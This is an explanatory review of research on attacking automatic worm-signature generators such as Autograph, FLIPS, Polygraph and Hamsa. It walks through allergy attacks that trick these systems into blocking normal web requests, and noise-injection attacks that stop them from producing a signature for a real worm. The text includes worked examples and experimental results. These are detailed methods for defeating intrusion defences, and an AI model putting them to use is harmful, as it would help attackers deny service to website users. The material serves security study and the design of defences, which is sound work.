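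Autograph first cuts each flow into content blocks, which are the candidates for signatures. Cutting every flow into blocks of the same length would make the system easy to evade, because one extra byte near the start would shift all the later boundaries. Autograph therefore lets the content determine where a block ends. It slides a short window along the flow and computes a number r, called a fingerprint, from the bytes inside the window. A block ends wherever

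r ≡ B (mod a),

meaning that r and B leave the same remainder when divided by a. B is a fixed value called the breakmark. In random content, about one position in a meets the condition, so a sets the average block length. An extra byte changes the block it falls in but usually leaves the others intact.

Very short blocks would match too much normal traffic, so Autograph sets a minimum block length, m. It ignores any breakmark that would make a block shorter than m and continues to the next one. If fewer than m bytes remain at the end of a flow, it creates a final block from the flow's last m bytes, which overlaps the previous block. Autograph also sets a maximum block length, which was 1,024 bytes in Kim and Karp's tests.

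Autograph then discards every block that came from only one sender, because such blocks usually came from faulty but harmless machines. It publishes the block that occurs in the most flows as a signature, removes the flows that contain it, and counts again. Suppose a pool has ten flows. Block A occurs in six of them, block B in five (four of which also contain A), and block C in the three flows that contain neither A nor B. Autograph picks A first. Of the four remaining flows, one contains B and three contain C, so Autograph picks C next, although B was more common at the start. It stops when the signatures cover a set share of the pool, for example 95 percent.

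The last safeguard is a blacklist of strings that the administrator does not want as signatures. Autograph discards any candidate contained in a blacklist entry. Kim and Karp envisage a training period in which a person reviews the signatures and blacklists those that match common requests, such as the opening line of a request for a site's home page. In their experience, two to six entries were enough to significantly reduce false positives from web traffic.

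These safeguards worked well against accidental noise. Kim and Karp tested Autograph on a day's web traffic from a research institute in Berkeley, where about 5 percent of the flows in the suspicious pool were innocuous. Without a blacklist, and with a coverage target between 90 and 94.8 percent, the signatures caught every worm flow in that traffic and matched no normal ones. At higher targets, Autograph began turning parts of ordinary requests into signatures. In a simulated outbreak with 63 monitors on different networks, one combination of settings produced a signature before the worm had infected 2 percent of vulnerable hosts, with no false positives.

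The monitors in that simulation also shared the addresses of scanners. With sharing, the first monitor to collect five worm flows did so after about 1,500 seconds instead of nearly 4,000. Sharing would presumably help an attacker too, because every monitor would treat the attacker's machines as suspicious after they scanned just one network.

Autograph tolerated the noise in the Berkeley traffic because the innocuous flows shared very little content, but an attacker can send any number of innocuous flows with the same content.

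### Getting around the blacklist

If no part of the target request is on the blacklist, the attack is simple. The attacker's machines scan the network and then send the complete request many times, until its blocks are among the most common in the suspicious pool. Chung and Mok expected this to work in most cases, because Autograph makes few mistakes during training and so gives the administrator few strings to blacklist. But they designed their attack for the worst case, in which every block of the request is on the blacklist.

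A toy version of Autograph shows how this can work. Suppose it ends a block after every slash, the minimum block length is five characters, and a customer's request for the order page reads "GETshop/orders/today/". The administrator has blacklisted all three of its blocks. The attacker can send the whole request or just a fragment of it:

| Content sent | Blocks | Blocks not covered by the blacklist |
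|---|---|---|
| GETshop/orders/today/ | GETshop/, orders/, today/ | none |
| op/orders/today/ | op/orders/, today/ | op/orders/ |
| Tshop/ord | Tshop/, p/ord | p/ord |

The fragment in the second row starts just before a boundary. Ending the block at the first slash would give "op/", which is too short, so Autograph continues to the next slash. The resulting block, "op/orders/", contains parts of two blacklisted blocks but is not contained in either, so the blacklist does not exclude it. In the third row, "Tshop/" is part of a blacklisted block, but only three characters remain after it, so Autograph makes a final block from the last five characters. This block also straddles a boundary.

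Both new blocks occur in the customer's complete request, so a signature made from either one would block the order page and any other request that contains the same characters.

The blacklist fails here because it contains separate blocks. If the administrator had entered the whole request as one string, that entry would contain both new blocks and Autograph would discard them. But during the training period the administrator sees only blocks that Autograph has proposed as signatures, and someone would have to add the complete request for every page worth protecting.

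A real attacker would not know where the block boundaries lie, because the breakmark and the block lengths are private settings. Kim and Karp let each monitor choose its own breakmark to make it harder for worm authors to arrange their bytes around known boundaries. This secrecy helps less against an allergy attack, because the attacker can cut the request at random places and needs only one fragment to produce a new block.

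### The experiment

Chung and Mok chose three pages from the website of their computer science department at the University of Texas: the home page, Mok's own page, and a course assignment several levels down. For each setting of Autograph, they built a blacklist from the requests for these pages and five related ones. They fed Autograph the complete requests, blacklisted every signature it produced, and repeated this until it produced no more.

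In each round of the attack, two machines sent the same 30 random fragments of a request, and each machine sent every fragment 50 times. Autograph rejects blocks that come from only one sender, so the attack needs at least two machines. The researchers ran ten rounds for each fragment length (40, 80, 120 and 160 bytes). They repeated the test with average block lengths from 16 to 128 bytes and minimum block lengths from 16 to 64 bytes.

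Whenever the fragments were at least as long as the minimum block, eight or more of the ten rounds produced a signature, and one signature is enough to block the target request completely. Fragments of 40 bytes could not produce a signature when the minimum block was 64 bytes.

The attack produced fewer signatures when the average block was longer, because the request then has fewer block boundaries to straddle. It produced more when the minimum block length was higher. Chung and Mok think this is because the final block of a fragment (such as "p/ord" in the toy case) is then longer and more likely to cross a boundary. Kim and Karp had found that raising both lengths reduced accidental false positives, so an administrator who raised the minimum for that reason would have made the attack easier.

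Chung and Mok ran all these tests offline. They recorded the traffic at the two sending machines and fed the recordings to Autograph, so they could test the same attack with many settings. But the recordings contained none of the unrelated scans and small worm outbreaks that a monitor on a live network would also pick up. If enough of that traffic reached the suspicious pool, the attacker's fragments might no longer be common enough to become signatures. Chung and Mok respond that an attacker could send each fragment 200 times from each of 20 machines, which would put 4,000 copies in the pool.

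Even the original attack might have been large enough for a quiet network. One round sends 3,000 flows (2 machines × 30 fragments × 50 copies). Kim and Karp counted 1,396 worm flows in the one-day Berkeley recording. If about 5 percent of the suspicious flows were innocuous, the day's suspicious traffic came to at most about 1,500 flows. A major outbreak would produce far more, and the experiment doesn't show how the attack would fare during one.

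Chung and Mok measured how often Autograph produced a signature, but they did not install the signatures in a working IDS to see which visitors lost access. The effect would have depended on the visitor's browser, because browsers add their own text to each request and the target requests had been created with Internet Explorer. People using other browsers would mostly have been unaffected. An attacker could repeat the process for each popular browser, which Chung and Mok thought would not be very difficult because only a few were in wide use.

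For Internet Explorer users, however, many of the signatures matched every web request the browser sent, so they would have blocked far more than the target. This suits an attacker who wants to shut down a whole website, but not one who wants to remove a single page without attracting attention. The problem arises when parts of the target request are on the blacklist, because the attacker then has to settle for whichever straddling block Autograph accepts.

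### Why the generators are vulnerable

Chung and Mok tested only Autograph. They examined eight other systems on paper, because they either had no access to the software or could not collect the normal traffic it needed without violating people's privacy. From this analysis, they identified one root cause and two conditions that make the attack easier.

The allergy attack works because the generators don't check what the bytes do. Autograph selects bytes only by how often they occur, whether or not they help take over a server. A piece of a normal request can therefore become a signature even though it plays no part in any attack.

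Honeycomb has the same weakness. An attacker who sends the same request to enough random addresses will eventually reach its decoys several times and supply the shared string that Honeycomb looks for. Chung and Mok believe an attacker could reach EarlyBird's threshold of 30 senders by faking the senders' addresses, since EarlyBird does not check that a real connection exists. Even if it did, an attacker would need to control only 30 machines.

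A more sophisticated signature does not help if the generator still doesn't check what the bytes do. Krügel and colleagues built a system that looks for program code in network traffic and compares its structure, so that small changes to a worm's instructions do not hide it. But the system never establishes that the code belongs to a worm or that the receiving machine would run it. An attacker could therefore send out pieces of a harmless program until the system blocked that program. Chung and Mok suggest that the target could be a security patch or a worm removal tool, so the defence would stop its own users from repairing their machines.

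The attack is easier when the initial classifier sometimes mistakes innocuous flows for worms, because an attacker can then usually get flows into the suspicious pool just by sending them to or from the right addresses. Against systems that monitor the server program itself, such as TaintCheck, the attacker needs a real exploit. This takes more work and carries more risk, but the attack is still possible.

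The attacker also benefits if the system detects suspicious flows by one property and matches signatures on another. Autograph detects a scanner by its failed connections but builds signatures from the content of its successful ones. The attacker can therefore fill those successful connections with any content and still have them classified as suspicious. When a customer later sends the same content, the IDS blocks it, even though the customer has never scanned anything and Autograph's own classifier would not flag the traffic.

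Wang, Cretu and Stolfo had proposed a system with the same weakness. Several cooperating sites each run PAYL, a detector that learns how often each byte value occurs in normal traffic and flags packets with an unusual mixture. The sites compare their flagged packets, and content that turns up at several sites becomes a signature. An attacker can take a normal request and add a short run of rare bytes so that PAYL flags it. Requiring agreement between sites doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker can send the same packet to all of them. The resulting signature consists mostly of the normal request.

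### FLIPS: an accurate detector is not enough

An allergy attack can succeed even when the detector never raises a false alarm. In *FLIPS*, Locasto, Wang and colleagues described a system that combines PAYL with instruction set randomisation, a technique that scrambles the instruction codes a server accepts. Code injected from outside isn't scrambled in the right way, so it fails to run and reveals the attack. Chung and Mok accept that this detector has no false positives, but they describe a way to make FLIPS block a normal request.

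FLIPS stores every web request that PAYL considers suspicious. When the second detector catches injected code, FLIPS copies the first kilobyte of that code from memory and searches the stored requests for the one that most resembles it. That request becomes the signature. FLIPS measures the similarity of two strings as

2C / (S₁ + S₂),

where S₁ and S₂ are their lengths and C is the length of the longest unbroken string they share. Identical strings score 1, and strings with nothing in common score 0. FLIPS later blocks any request that is similar enough to the signature, so an exact match isn't necessary.

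In Chung and Mok's example, the target is the 475-byte request for the department's home page. The attacker sends two requests at the same time. The shorter one is the target request followed by 100 bytes of filler. The filler repeats a byte that rarely occurs in web requests, so PAYL flags the request and FLIPS stores it. The longer one, about 1,050 bytes, contains a real code-injection attack with a copy of the shorter request in place of the injected code.

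The detector correctly identifies the longer request as an attack and stops it. The copied kilobyte of memory now begins with the target request and the filler, followed by whatever happens to come next in memory. Taking a kilobyte as 1,000 bytes and assuming that the shared string is exactly the 575 copied bytes, the scores are:

| Comparison | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Copied memory and the shorter request | 2 × 575 / (575 + 1,000) | 0.73 |
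| Copied memory and the longer request | 2 × 575 / (1,050 + 1,000) | 0.56 |
| Signature and a customer's normal request | 2 × 475 / (575 + 475) | 0.90 |

The shorter request scores higher because it contains little besides the shared string, so FLIPS makes it the signature, even though the longer request carried out the attack. A customer's request for the home page then scores 0.90 against this signature. Chung and Mok report that this is well above the threshold FLIPS used, so FLIPS blocks the request.

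The filler hardly lowers the final score, and it hinders the attacker less as the target request gets longer. If the target request is L bytes and the filler is f bytes, a normal copy of the request scores 2L / (2L + f). With 100 bytes of filler, a 200-byte request scores 0.80 and a 1,000-byte request scores 0.95.

The detector works correctly in this example. The error occurs afterwards, when FLIPS treats the stored request most similar to the injected code as the one that delivered it. FLIPS also never checks which bytes of that request the attack needed, and in this case the attack needed none.

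Chung and Mok did not try this on a running copy of FLIPS. An attacker would also need a working exploit for the server, and would gain no access with it because the detector stops the injected code. The accurate detector therefore makes the attack harder but does not prevent it. Chung and Mok found no such weakness in Vigilante, which identifies dangerous inputs from the server program's execution.

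A simple test against normal traffic would expose the FLIPS signature, since it matches a request that people send to the site every day. Polygraph runs this kind of test when it estimates false positives on its innocuous pool, so Chung and Mok also proposed attacking requests that nobody has sent yet.

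## Checking a signature before it is deployed

The obvious defence against the allergy attack is to test every new signature on recorded normal traffic and discard it if it matches too much of it. Polygraph and Hamsa do this with their innocuous pools, and EarlyBird's designers suggested it for theirs. Even a few hours of recorded traffic would probably have exposed the FLIPS signature and many of Autograph's, because they matched requests that people send every day.

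Chung and Mok at first doubted that the test was practical, because the recorded traffic would take too much memory and searching it would take too long. They cited Polygraph's ten-minute runs, but Polygraph spent most of that time clustering, and testing a few finished signatures is far less work. Li and colleagues ran Hamsa with 100 MB of normal traffic in about 500 MB of memory. When Hamsa read the traffic from disk as needed, it used only about 112 MB and took 5 to 10 seconds longer.

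That pool was small, however. If a request takes up about a kilobyte, 100 MB holds 100,000 requests, which a site with a million requests a day receives in under two and a half hours. A larger pool needs more memory or time, but that alone is not a strong reason to give up the test. A more serious problem is that the pool contains only past traffic.

### Requests that nobody has sent yet

EarlyBird's designers foresaw that an attacker who knows about a document before its release could simulate a worm containing strings unique to that document. The resulting signature would match nothing in the recorded traffic but would block the document as soon as it came out. Chung and Mok call this a type II allergy attack.

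The attacker often needs no inside knowledge, because many web addresses are predictable. News sites put the date in them, Amazon used ISBNs, and Microsoft numbered its security bulletins in sequence (MS05-053, for example). Browsers also send dates in conditional requests, which fetch a page only if it has changed since the last visit.

Suppose a news site puts the month and day in the address of each article, as in "/03/14/storm". Of its 1,000 daily requests, 100 are for articles published that day and 50 are for articles from the day before. On 10 March, an attacker gets flows containing "/03/14/" into the suspicious pool, and the generator proposes that string as a signature. The administrator accepts signatures that match at most 1 percent of normal traffic.

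| Normal traffic | Requests containing "/03/14/" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded from 4 to 10 March | 0 of 7,000 | 0% |
| On 14 March | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| On 15 March | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |

The test is correct on 10 March, when the signature matches no normal requests, but four days later the signature blocks every new article.

An outdated pool gives the attacker more strings to use. If the recording ends on 7 March and the attack is on 14 March, the attacker can use seven strings, from "/03/08/" to "/03/14/". None of them occurs in the recording, but together they immediately block a week of articles.

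### Measuring the damage to a website

A signature like this blocks only some pages of a site, and a blocked page matters more if many visitors would have opened it. Chung and Mok (2007), in *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, therefore measured the damage as the probability that a visitor clicks on a link to a blocked page. They adapted PageRank, which ranks web pages using a model of a surfer who clicks on links at random.

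In their version, every visit starts at the site's home page. On each page, the visitor clicks on a random link with probability d = 0.85 and otherwise leaves the site. The rank of a page, PR, is the expected number of times a visitor sees it during one visit. Blocked pages have a rank of zero, but links to them still count, because visitors can't tell which links are broken. The broken link probability is

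BLP = Σ over blocked pages p of [ d × Σ over pages q linking to p of PR(q) / L(q) ],

where L(q) is the number of pages that q links to. The model ends the visit at the first broken link, so nobody reaches two blocked pages and the probabilities simply add up.

For example, a home page links to four pages, including a sports page and a blocked article. The sports page links to the same article and one other page. There are no other links. The chance of clicking straight from the home page to the article is 0.85 / 4, or about 0.21. The sports page also has a rank of 0.21, and half of the clicks from it go to the article, which adds 0.85 × 0.21 / 2, or 0.09. The BLP is the sum, 0.30, so three visitors in ten hit the broken link.

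Real readers don't choose links at random, so the results are rough estimates. Chung and Mok also use the BLP to predict how much normal traffic a signature would match in the test, reasoning that one visit closely resembles one network connection. If a browser spreads a visit over several connections, the signature will match a smaller share of them and pass the test more easily.

### Dates and timestamps

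To apply the measure to a real site, Chung and Mok used a crawler, a program that follows links and records the pages it finds. They ran it on CNN.com at 9 a.m. and noon every day from 16 February to 9 March 2007. Each crawl went up to five clicks from the home page and found more than 5,000 addresses, some on related sites. They then calculated the BLP of signatures such as "/02/24/".

For the five dates they examined most closely, 24 to 28 February, the BLP was zero until the day arrived. Signatures for some other dates matched a few pages early. For instance, "/02/21/" occurred in two addresses from a 2005 issue of *Money* magazine. But before those dates, the BLP of these signatures stayed below 0.00015 percent, well under the strictest limit in the Polygraph experiments, 0.001 percent.

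On the date it targeted, a single signature gave visitors a more than 6 percent chance of hitting a broken link by 9 a.m. The lowest figures came from a weekend. On weekdays, the chance was as high as 12 percent at 9 a.m. and 20 percent at noon. With a pool two days old, an attacker could use two dates and nearly double the damage. With a pool a week old, seven signatures raised the chance to 25 to 30 percent. These signatures would also take effect at once, whereas a signature for a future date does nothing until that day, then blocks more as the site publishes new pages.

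An attacker could similarly target cookies, the short pieces of text that a website stores in the browser and receives back with each later request. Amazon's cookies included a time value that expired after a week. If the pool was more than a week old, seven signatures could match every valid value and make the whole site unreachable. With an up-to-date pool, the attack would block only visitors whose cookies Amazon renewed on the chosen day.

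A fresh pool therefore limits the type II attack considerably, but it makes another attack easier. Before releasing a worm, an attacker can send harmless requests that resemble it, so that the worm's true signature appears to match normal traffic and the generator rejects it. Polygraph's designers therefore recommended using traffic that was perhaps a month old, and Li and colleagues recommended sampling it over a longer period.

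Sampling over a longer period also helps the allergy attacker, because it dilutes recent traffic. Suppose a date appears in 20 percent of today's requests and in none from the previous 30 days. In a pool covering the 31 days, it appears in 0.65 percent of requests, so it passes a test with a 1 percent limit. Yesterday's date, which appeared in 20 percent of requests yesterday and 10 percent today, also passes, at 0.97 percent. Chung and Mok calculate that a pool covering more than 40 days would probably let through enough dates to do as much damage as a pool that is a week out of date.

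### Many signatures that each block a little

Chung and Mok also describe a type III attack, which works even if the pool is up to date. The attacker makes the generator produce many signatures that each match too little normal traffic to fail the test, but together block a large part of it.

The attack works only if the generator accepts signatures with a few false positives and normal traffic is varied enough for the attacker to divide it into small parts. The first condition is hard to avoid, because recorded traffic usually contains a few odd flows. Perdisci and colleagues found that the true invariants of their test worm matched 0.007 percent of their normal traffic, so a generator that allowed no matches would have rejected the correct signature.

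Large websites easily meet the second requirement. Most pages on CNN.com attract only a small share of visits, so a signature for any one of them stays under a 1 percent limit. Chung and Mok used ten-byte pieces of these pages' addresses as signatures, starting with the most damaging. The first 50 signatures always produced a BLP of more than 25 percent, and another 50 raised it to about 60 percent.

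Search engines have even more varied traffic. According to Hitwise, a company that measured web use, the most popular search term in the United States in February 2007 was "myspace", with 1.07 percent of searches. The tenth most popular had only 0.14 percent. An attacker could therefore block searches for almost any chosen term. Chung and Mok give presidential candidates' names as an example and point out that Google would also lose income from advertisements linked to the blocked terms.

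Some websites add variety by giving each visitor an identifier. Google's cookies included one with 16 hexadecimal digits. The first two digits have 256 possible combinations, and in samples of 100,000 cookies each combination occurred in 0.33 to 0.47 percent of them. A signature matching any one combination would pass the test, and the full set of 256 signatures would block nearly everyone.

A stricter limit makes the type III attack much harder. At 0.01 percent, more than 1,000 signatures for CNN.com pages would produce a BLP of less than 2 percent. Against Google's cookies, the attacker would have to use the first four digits, which would require 65,536 signatures. But a stricter limit also makes it easier to get a worm's true signature rejected. In a pool of 100,000 flows, an attacker would need to plant about ten fake requests instead of about a thousand.

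The generator could instead test all its signatures together. Polygraph's Bayes method in effect does this within each run, since it produces one signature for the whole suspicious pool. The attacker then has to spread the attack over many runs. A limit on the combined false positives of all deployed signatures would cap the total damage, but the attacker could use up the allowance with fake signatures, leaving none for a real worm's signature. The generator would then have to drop some signatures without knowing which were fake.

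### Trying the attacks on Polygraph and Hamsa

The figures for CNN.com are based on the assumption that an attacker can obtain any signature that passes the test. To check this assumption, Chung and Mok ran three attacks against Polygraph and their own version of Hamsa: the date attack, the attack on less popular CNN.com pages and the attack on Google's identifiers.

Experiments on the CNN.com attacks used 50,000 simulated visits as the innocuous pool and another 150,000 to measure false positives. The suspicious pool contained three copies of each target string. Hamsa and Polygraph's conjunction and token-subsequence methods produced the signatures in one run. For the date attack, the measured false positives were within 1 percent of the predicted BLP. For the attack on less popular pages, they were lower than predicted by less than 6.2 percent.

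Polygraph's Bayes method took longer to poison because it limits combined false positives. The researchers had to feed it five strings at a time, and they needed nearly 100 runs to cover the less popular CNN.com pages and about 130 for the Google identifiers. At one run every ten minutes, 130 runs would take almost 22 hours. The signatures from every method eventually blocked all the Google cookies in the test.

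Chung and Mok made their attack easier by removing Hamsa's rule that a token must occur in at least 15 percent of the suspicious flows. That rule would have limited the attack to six signatures per run. They argue that the same attacks would work against the original Hamsa over several rounds.

A larger gap in the evidence is that the researchers placed the attack flows directly in the suspicious pool. Their experiments show that the test on normal traffic does not stop the attacks once the flows are there. They don't show how easily an attacker could get the flows past a particular initial classifier, or what would happen if real worm flows greatly outnumbered the attack flows.

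### Comparing notes, human review and repeated tests

Kim and Karp suggested having monitors on many networks check each candidate signature for false positives. Chung and Mok object that an attacker could attack all the participating sites in parallel. The objection is convincing if the sites only check whether others have seen the same suspicious content, but less so if each site tests the signature on its own normal traffic, because the attacker's flows in a site's suspicious pool don't change what the site's customers request.

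Comparing a signature with other sites' traffic records would in effect give every site a larger and more varied innocuous pool, and it would catch signatures that match all web requests from a popular browser. But other sites have no records of requests for a particular shop's order page, so a signature that blocks only that page would pass their checks. A signature that matches a future date would pass at every site, because requests with that date are not yet in any site's records.

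Nemean's designers relied on a person to check the signatures. Chung and Mok reply that manual review gives up the speed that automatic generation was meant to provide, and that a reviewer may face many signatures, with fake ones mixed in among those for a real worm. They also expect administrators to switch the system off if every signature has to be checked by hand.

It would be better to deploy signatures immediately and review them afterwards, which would work well against some of the attacks. A person can easily recognise a date, and Chung and Mok acknowledge that the date attack is easy to identify once visitors report broken links. A set of 256 signatures all containing the same Google cookie name would be just as easy to spot. Signatures for less popular pages are harder to notice because each causes few complaints, and an attacker could keep adding more while the reviewer removes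 the old ones.

The remaining option is to keep testing signatures after deployment. Chung and Mok consider this necessary against type II attacks unless the defender can identify every part of the traffic that changes over time. They think the tests would have to run constantly, because too many events can change normal traffic for the defender to list them all and test only when one occurs. Hamsa is probably fast enough to make a test every few minutes practical. A date signature that reaches a BLP of 6 percent by 9 a.m. would probably exceed a 1 percent limit earlier that morning, so the generator could withdraw it before most visitors noticed.

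For this to work, the system has to record requests before it filters them. Otherwise the newest traffic in the pool would contain none of the requests the signature blocks, and the signature would appear to have no false positives. The system also has to distinguish a sudden rise in matches caused by customers from one caused by a worm outbreak, and it relies on the same initial classifier that the attacker has already fooled. Repeated tests do nothing against the type III attack, because each of its signatures stays below the limit in every test.

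## Fake samples that make the signature miss the worm

An allergy attack uses crafted flows in the suspicious pool to get normal traffic blocked, but crafted flows can also protect a worm. Perdisci and colleagues designed a noise injection attack that sends at least one harmless flow with every worm flow. The harmless flow resembles the worm but lacks its invariants. One harmless flow per worm flow makes half of the suspicious pool noise, well below the 80 percent that Polygraph was thought to tolerate.

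The worm makes each companion from its own current copy. It keeps the protocol framing, shuffles the other bytes, and copies in a few strings from the free bytes of the worm flow. It then breaks up any invariant that survived the shuffle by chance. A companion doesn't have to take over a server, so the attacker can put almost anything else in it.

### Why both flows reach the suspicious pool

An infected machine sends the worm flow and its companion to the same target at nearly the same time. Perdisci and colleagues argue that the usual initial classifiers would treat both as suspicious:

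- A honeypot records everything it receives, so it records both flows.
- The two-layer honeypot ignores the first companion, because it infects nothing. But the worm flow does infect a machine in the outer layer. That machine then sends out worm flows and companions of its own, and the system records all of them.
- Autograph's scan detection treats every successful connection from a scanner as suspicious, whatever it contains.
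- Shuffling bytes doesn't change how often each value occurs, so if a byte-frequency detector such as PAYL flags the worm flow, it will very likely flag the companion too. If the added strings disturb the mixture, the attacker can correct it with padding.

The researchers based this argument on the published designs. In their experiments, they put the flows into the suspicious pool without running any of these classifiers. The argument is strongest for honeypots and scan detection, which don't examine content.

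### How the wrong flows merge

Polygraph's clustering always merges the two clusters whose shared signature matches the least normal traffic. This keeps noise out of the worm's cluster if worm flows share more distinctive content with each other than with anything else in the pool. The companions are designed to share at least as much distinctive content with a worm flow as another worm flow does.

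Suppose the toy worm with the invariants GET, XY and QZ has sent three flows, each with a companion:

```
Worm 1        GETkfmpXYvtrbQZ
Companion 1   GETockfmpevtrbs
Worm 2        GETjdhuXYwgnsQZ
Companion 2   GETqijdhuawgnsk
Worm 3        GETzlbyXYcxeoQZ
Companion 3   GETfrzlbyicxeom
```

Companion 1 contains "kfmp" and "vtrb", both copied from worm 1, but neither XY nor QZ. The other two companions follow the same pattern. As before, all 1,000 requests in the innocuous pool contain GET, and one contains both XY and QZ. None of these requests contains the copied strings.

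| Flows merged | Conjunction signature | Normal requests matched, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm 1 and companion 1 | GET, kfmp, vtrb | 0 |
| Worm 1 and worm 2 | GET, XY, QZ | 1 |
| Worm 1 and companion 2 | GET | 1,000 |
| Companion 1 and companion 2 | GET | 1,000 |

Polygraph merges worm 1 with companion 1 because their signature matches the least normal traffic. Adding worm 2 to this pair would leave only GET in the signature. Merging worm 2 with worm 3 would still give the correct signature, but Polygraph merges worm 2 with companion 2 because their signature matches one fewer normal request in 1,000. It merges worm 3 with companion 3 for the same reason. Merging any of these three pairs would leave only GET, so Polygraph stops.

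No cluster contains two worm flows, so Polygraph never generates the signature that would have caught the worm. In this example it publishes nothing, because it requires at least three flows in a cluster. If each worm flow came with two fake flows containing the same copied strings, the clusters would be large enough, and Polygraph would publish signatures such as "GET, kfmp, vtrb". Later copies of the worm wouldn't match these signatures because their free bytes differ.

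Testing signatures on normal traffic doesn't help here. The false positive estimate leads Polygraph to choose the wrong merger, and the resulting signatures pass the test perfectly.

The attacker can make this outcome likely by copying enough bytes. If each byte of a token independently has the same probability p of matching normal traffic, tokens with b bytes in total match with probability pᵇ, so more bytes mean fewer expected false positives. In the toy case, the copied strings add eight bytes to the shared framing, while XY and QZ add four. In the experiments, each companion contained two copied five-byte strings, while only two bytes of the overwritten address stayed constant.

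The attack can still fail by chance. If worm 1 and worm 2 happened to share another string, their signature might also match no normal requests. Both mergers would then look equally good. Perdisci and colleagues assume that Polygraph picks one at random in that case. Such ties were probably common, since Newsome and colleagues found that signatures made from just two worm flows always included coincidental strings.

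### Making normal requests outscore the worm

The copied strings don't affect Polygraph's Bayes signature, which is generated without clustering. With ten worm flows and ten companions, each copied string occurs in only two of the 20 flows, and Polygraph uses only tokens that occur in at least a fifth of the pool. The invariants occur in half of the pool and still score high.

One crude solution is to send five fake flows with every worm flow. The worm's invariants then occur in only a sixth of the pool, so Polygraph leaves them out of the signature too. Perdisci and colleagues found a method that needs only one or two fake flows per worm flow.

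The attacker chooses a string that appears in perhaps 5 to 20 percent of normal flows but not in the worm itself. The worm cuts this string into overlapping pieces and scatters them through every companion. Each piece becomes a token with a modest score. A normal flow that contains the whole string also contains all the pieces, so it gets all their scores.

Suppose "newsletter" occurs in 100 of the 1,000 normal requests, none of which contains XY or QZ. It has six overlapping pieces of five letters: "newsl", "ewsle", "wslet", "slett", "lette" and "etter". Assume that these pieces occur only in "newsletter". Half of the suspicious pool consists of companions that contain all six, and the other half consists of worm flows. With logarithms to base 10, the scores are:

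| Token | Share of suspicious pool | Share of normal requests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| XY | 50% | 2% | 1.4 |
| QZ | 50% | 1% | 1.7 |
| Each piece of "newsletter" | 50% | 10% | 0.7 |

A worm flow scores 3.1, and a normal request for the newsletter scores 6 × 0.7 = 4.2. No threshold gives an acceptable result:

| Threshold | Worm flows caught | Normal requests matched, out of 1,000 |
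|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | all | 101 |
| 3.5 | none | 100 |
| 4.5 | none | 0 |

At a threshold of 3.5, the signature blocks the newsletter's readers and lets the worm through. If the administrator accepts at most 1 percent false positives, Polygraph has to set the threshold so high that the signature misses every copy of the worm.

The error comes from adding the scores as if the tokens occurred independently. In normal traffic the six pieces always occur together, so they should count as evidence only once, but the signature counts them six times. Newsome and colleagues assumed independence because it often holds approximately in practice, and they noted that a more complex model could drop the assumption. But an attacker can choose strings for which it fails.

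The attacker has to scatter the pieces. If every companion contained "newsletter" whole, Polygraph would treat it as a single token worth 0.7, because it discards strings that occur only inside longer ones. Scattering can also produce extra tokens. For example, "ewsl" occurs in both "newsl" and "ewsle", so Polygraph may count it separately.

Companions sent from different infected machines must all contain pieces of the same string, or the pieces won't be common enough to become tokens. These shared pieces interfere little with the attack on clustering, because a signature made of them would match about 10 percent of normal traffic, far too much for Polygraph to merge the companions.

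### The experiments

The Polygraph software was not publicly available, so Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. They used the Apache worm from the Polygraph experiments, along with web requests recorded on a busy academic network in October and November 2004. The innocuous pool contained 100,459 flows to 898 web servers. They tested on a separate set of 217,164 normal flows and 100 simulated copies of the worm.

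To find moderately common strings, Perdisci and colleagues searched 5,000 flows for strings of 6 to 15 bytes that occurred in 5 to 20 percent of them. They found about 300 candidates, many of them text that particular browsers add to their requests. The 5,000 flows came from the same network as the rest of the data, whereas a real attacker would usually have to use traffic from another network. The researchers expect the strings to be common on other networks too, because the flows involved many different servers and clients. That seems reasonable for text that comes from browsers.

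In the first experiment, the suspicious pool contained 10 worm flows and either 10 or 20 companions. The attack worked best with pieces of "Firefox/0.10.1" (an early version of the browser) and "shockwave-flash", each of which occurred in about 12 percent of requests. With one companion per worm flow, the highest threshold at which the signature caught every copy of the worm was 9.5. At that threshold, it also matched 11.74 percent of the innocuous pool, close to the share of requests that contained each string. At any higher threshold, it missed every copy.

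The individual pieces had low scores. In the signature from the test with two companions per worm flow, none of the pieces printed in the paper scored more than 1.74, while the address bytes scored 8.47. But a request containing one of the complete strings received the scores of many pieces at once.

The second set of experiments tested whether the attack could defeat all three kinds of signature at the same time. The pool contained five worm flows, each with one or two companions. The researchers counted the attack on the conjunction and token-subsequence signatures as successful if Polygraph produced no signature of that kind that matched the worm. For the Bayes signature, they required more than 1 percent false positives on the innocuous pool at a threshold that still detected the worm. They ran 45 trials with one pair of moderately common strings and 20 with another. The attack succeeded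 in the following shares of trials:

| Signature | First pair, one companion | First pair, two companions | Second pair, one companion | Second pair, two companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
| Token-subsequence | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three at once | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

Perdisci and colleagues conclude that 50 percent noise can prevent Polygraph from generating useful signatures most of the time. This is true of the conjunction and Bayes signatures taken separately, but not of the whole system. At that noise level, with one companion per worm flow, Polygraph still produced at least one useful signature in 56 to 80 percent of trials, and one is enough to stop the worm if the administrator deploys every signature Polygraph publishes. The attack defeated the whole system in most trials only with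 two companions per worm flow, or 67 percent noise. The success rates are rough, since 20 percent of 20 trials is only four successes.

The token-subsequence signature held up best. The researchers don't explain why, but one possible reason is that it keeps only strings that appear in the same order in both flows. A companion that contains the copied strings in a different order therefore has less in common with its worm flow. Even a useful signature might not stop the worm for good. Perdisci and colleagues suggest that the worm could also carry temporary strings and drop them later, so that a signature that depends on them stops working.

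These results come from a reimplementation, so the original Polygraph might have behaved somewhat differently. But Li and colleagues, who had received the source code from Polygraph's designers, used a different attack and also made Polygraph miss every copy of a worm at 50 percent noise. The weakness in clustering is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the reimplementation.

### Why ordinary noise was a poor test

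Polygraph withstood noise of 80 percent or more because its designers drew the noise at random from normal traffic. A random request usually has little in common with a worm flow except the framing, so Polygraph can keep the two apart, and adding more random requests hardly changes this.

A companion has more in common with its worm flow than other worm flows do. How much noise a generator tolerates therefore depends on what the noise contains, so a single percentage can't describe it.

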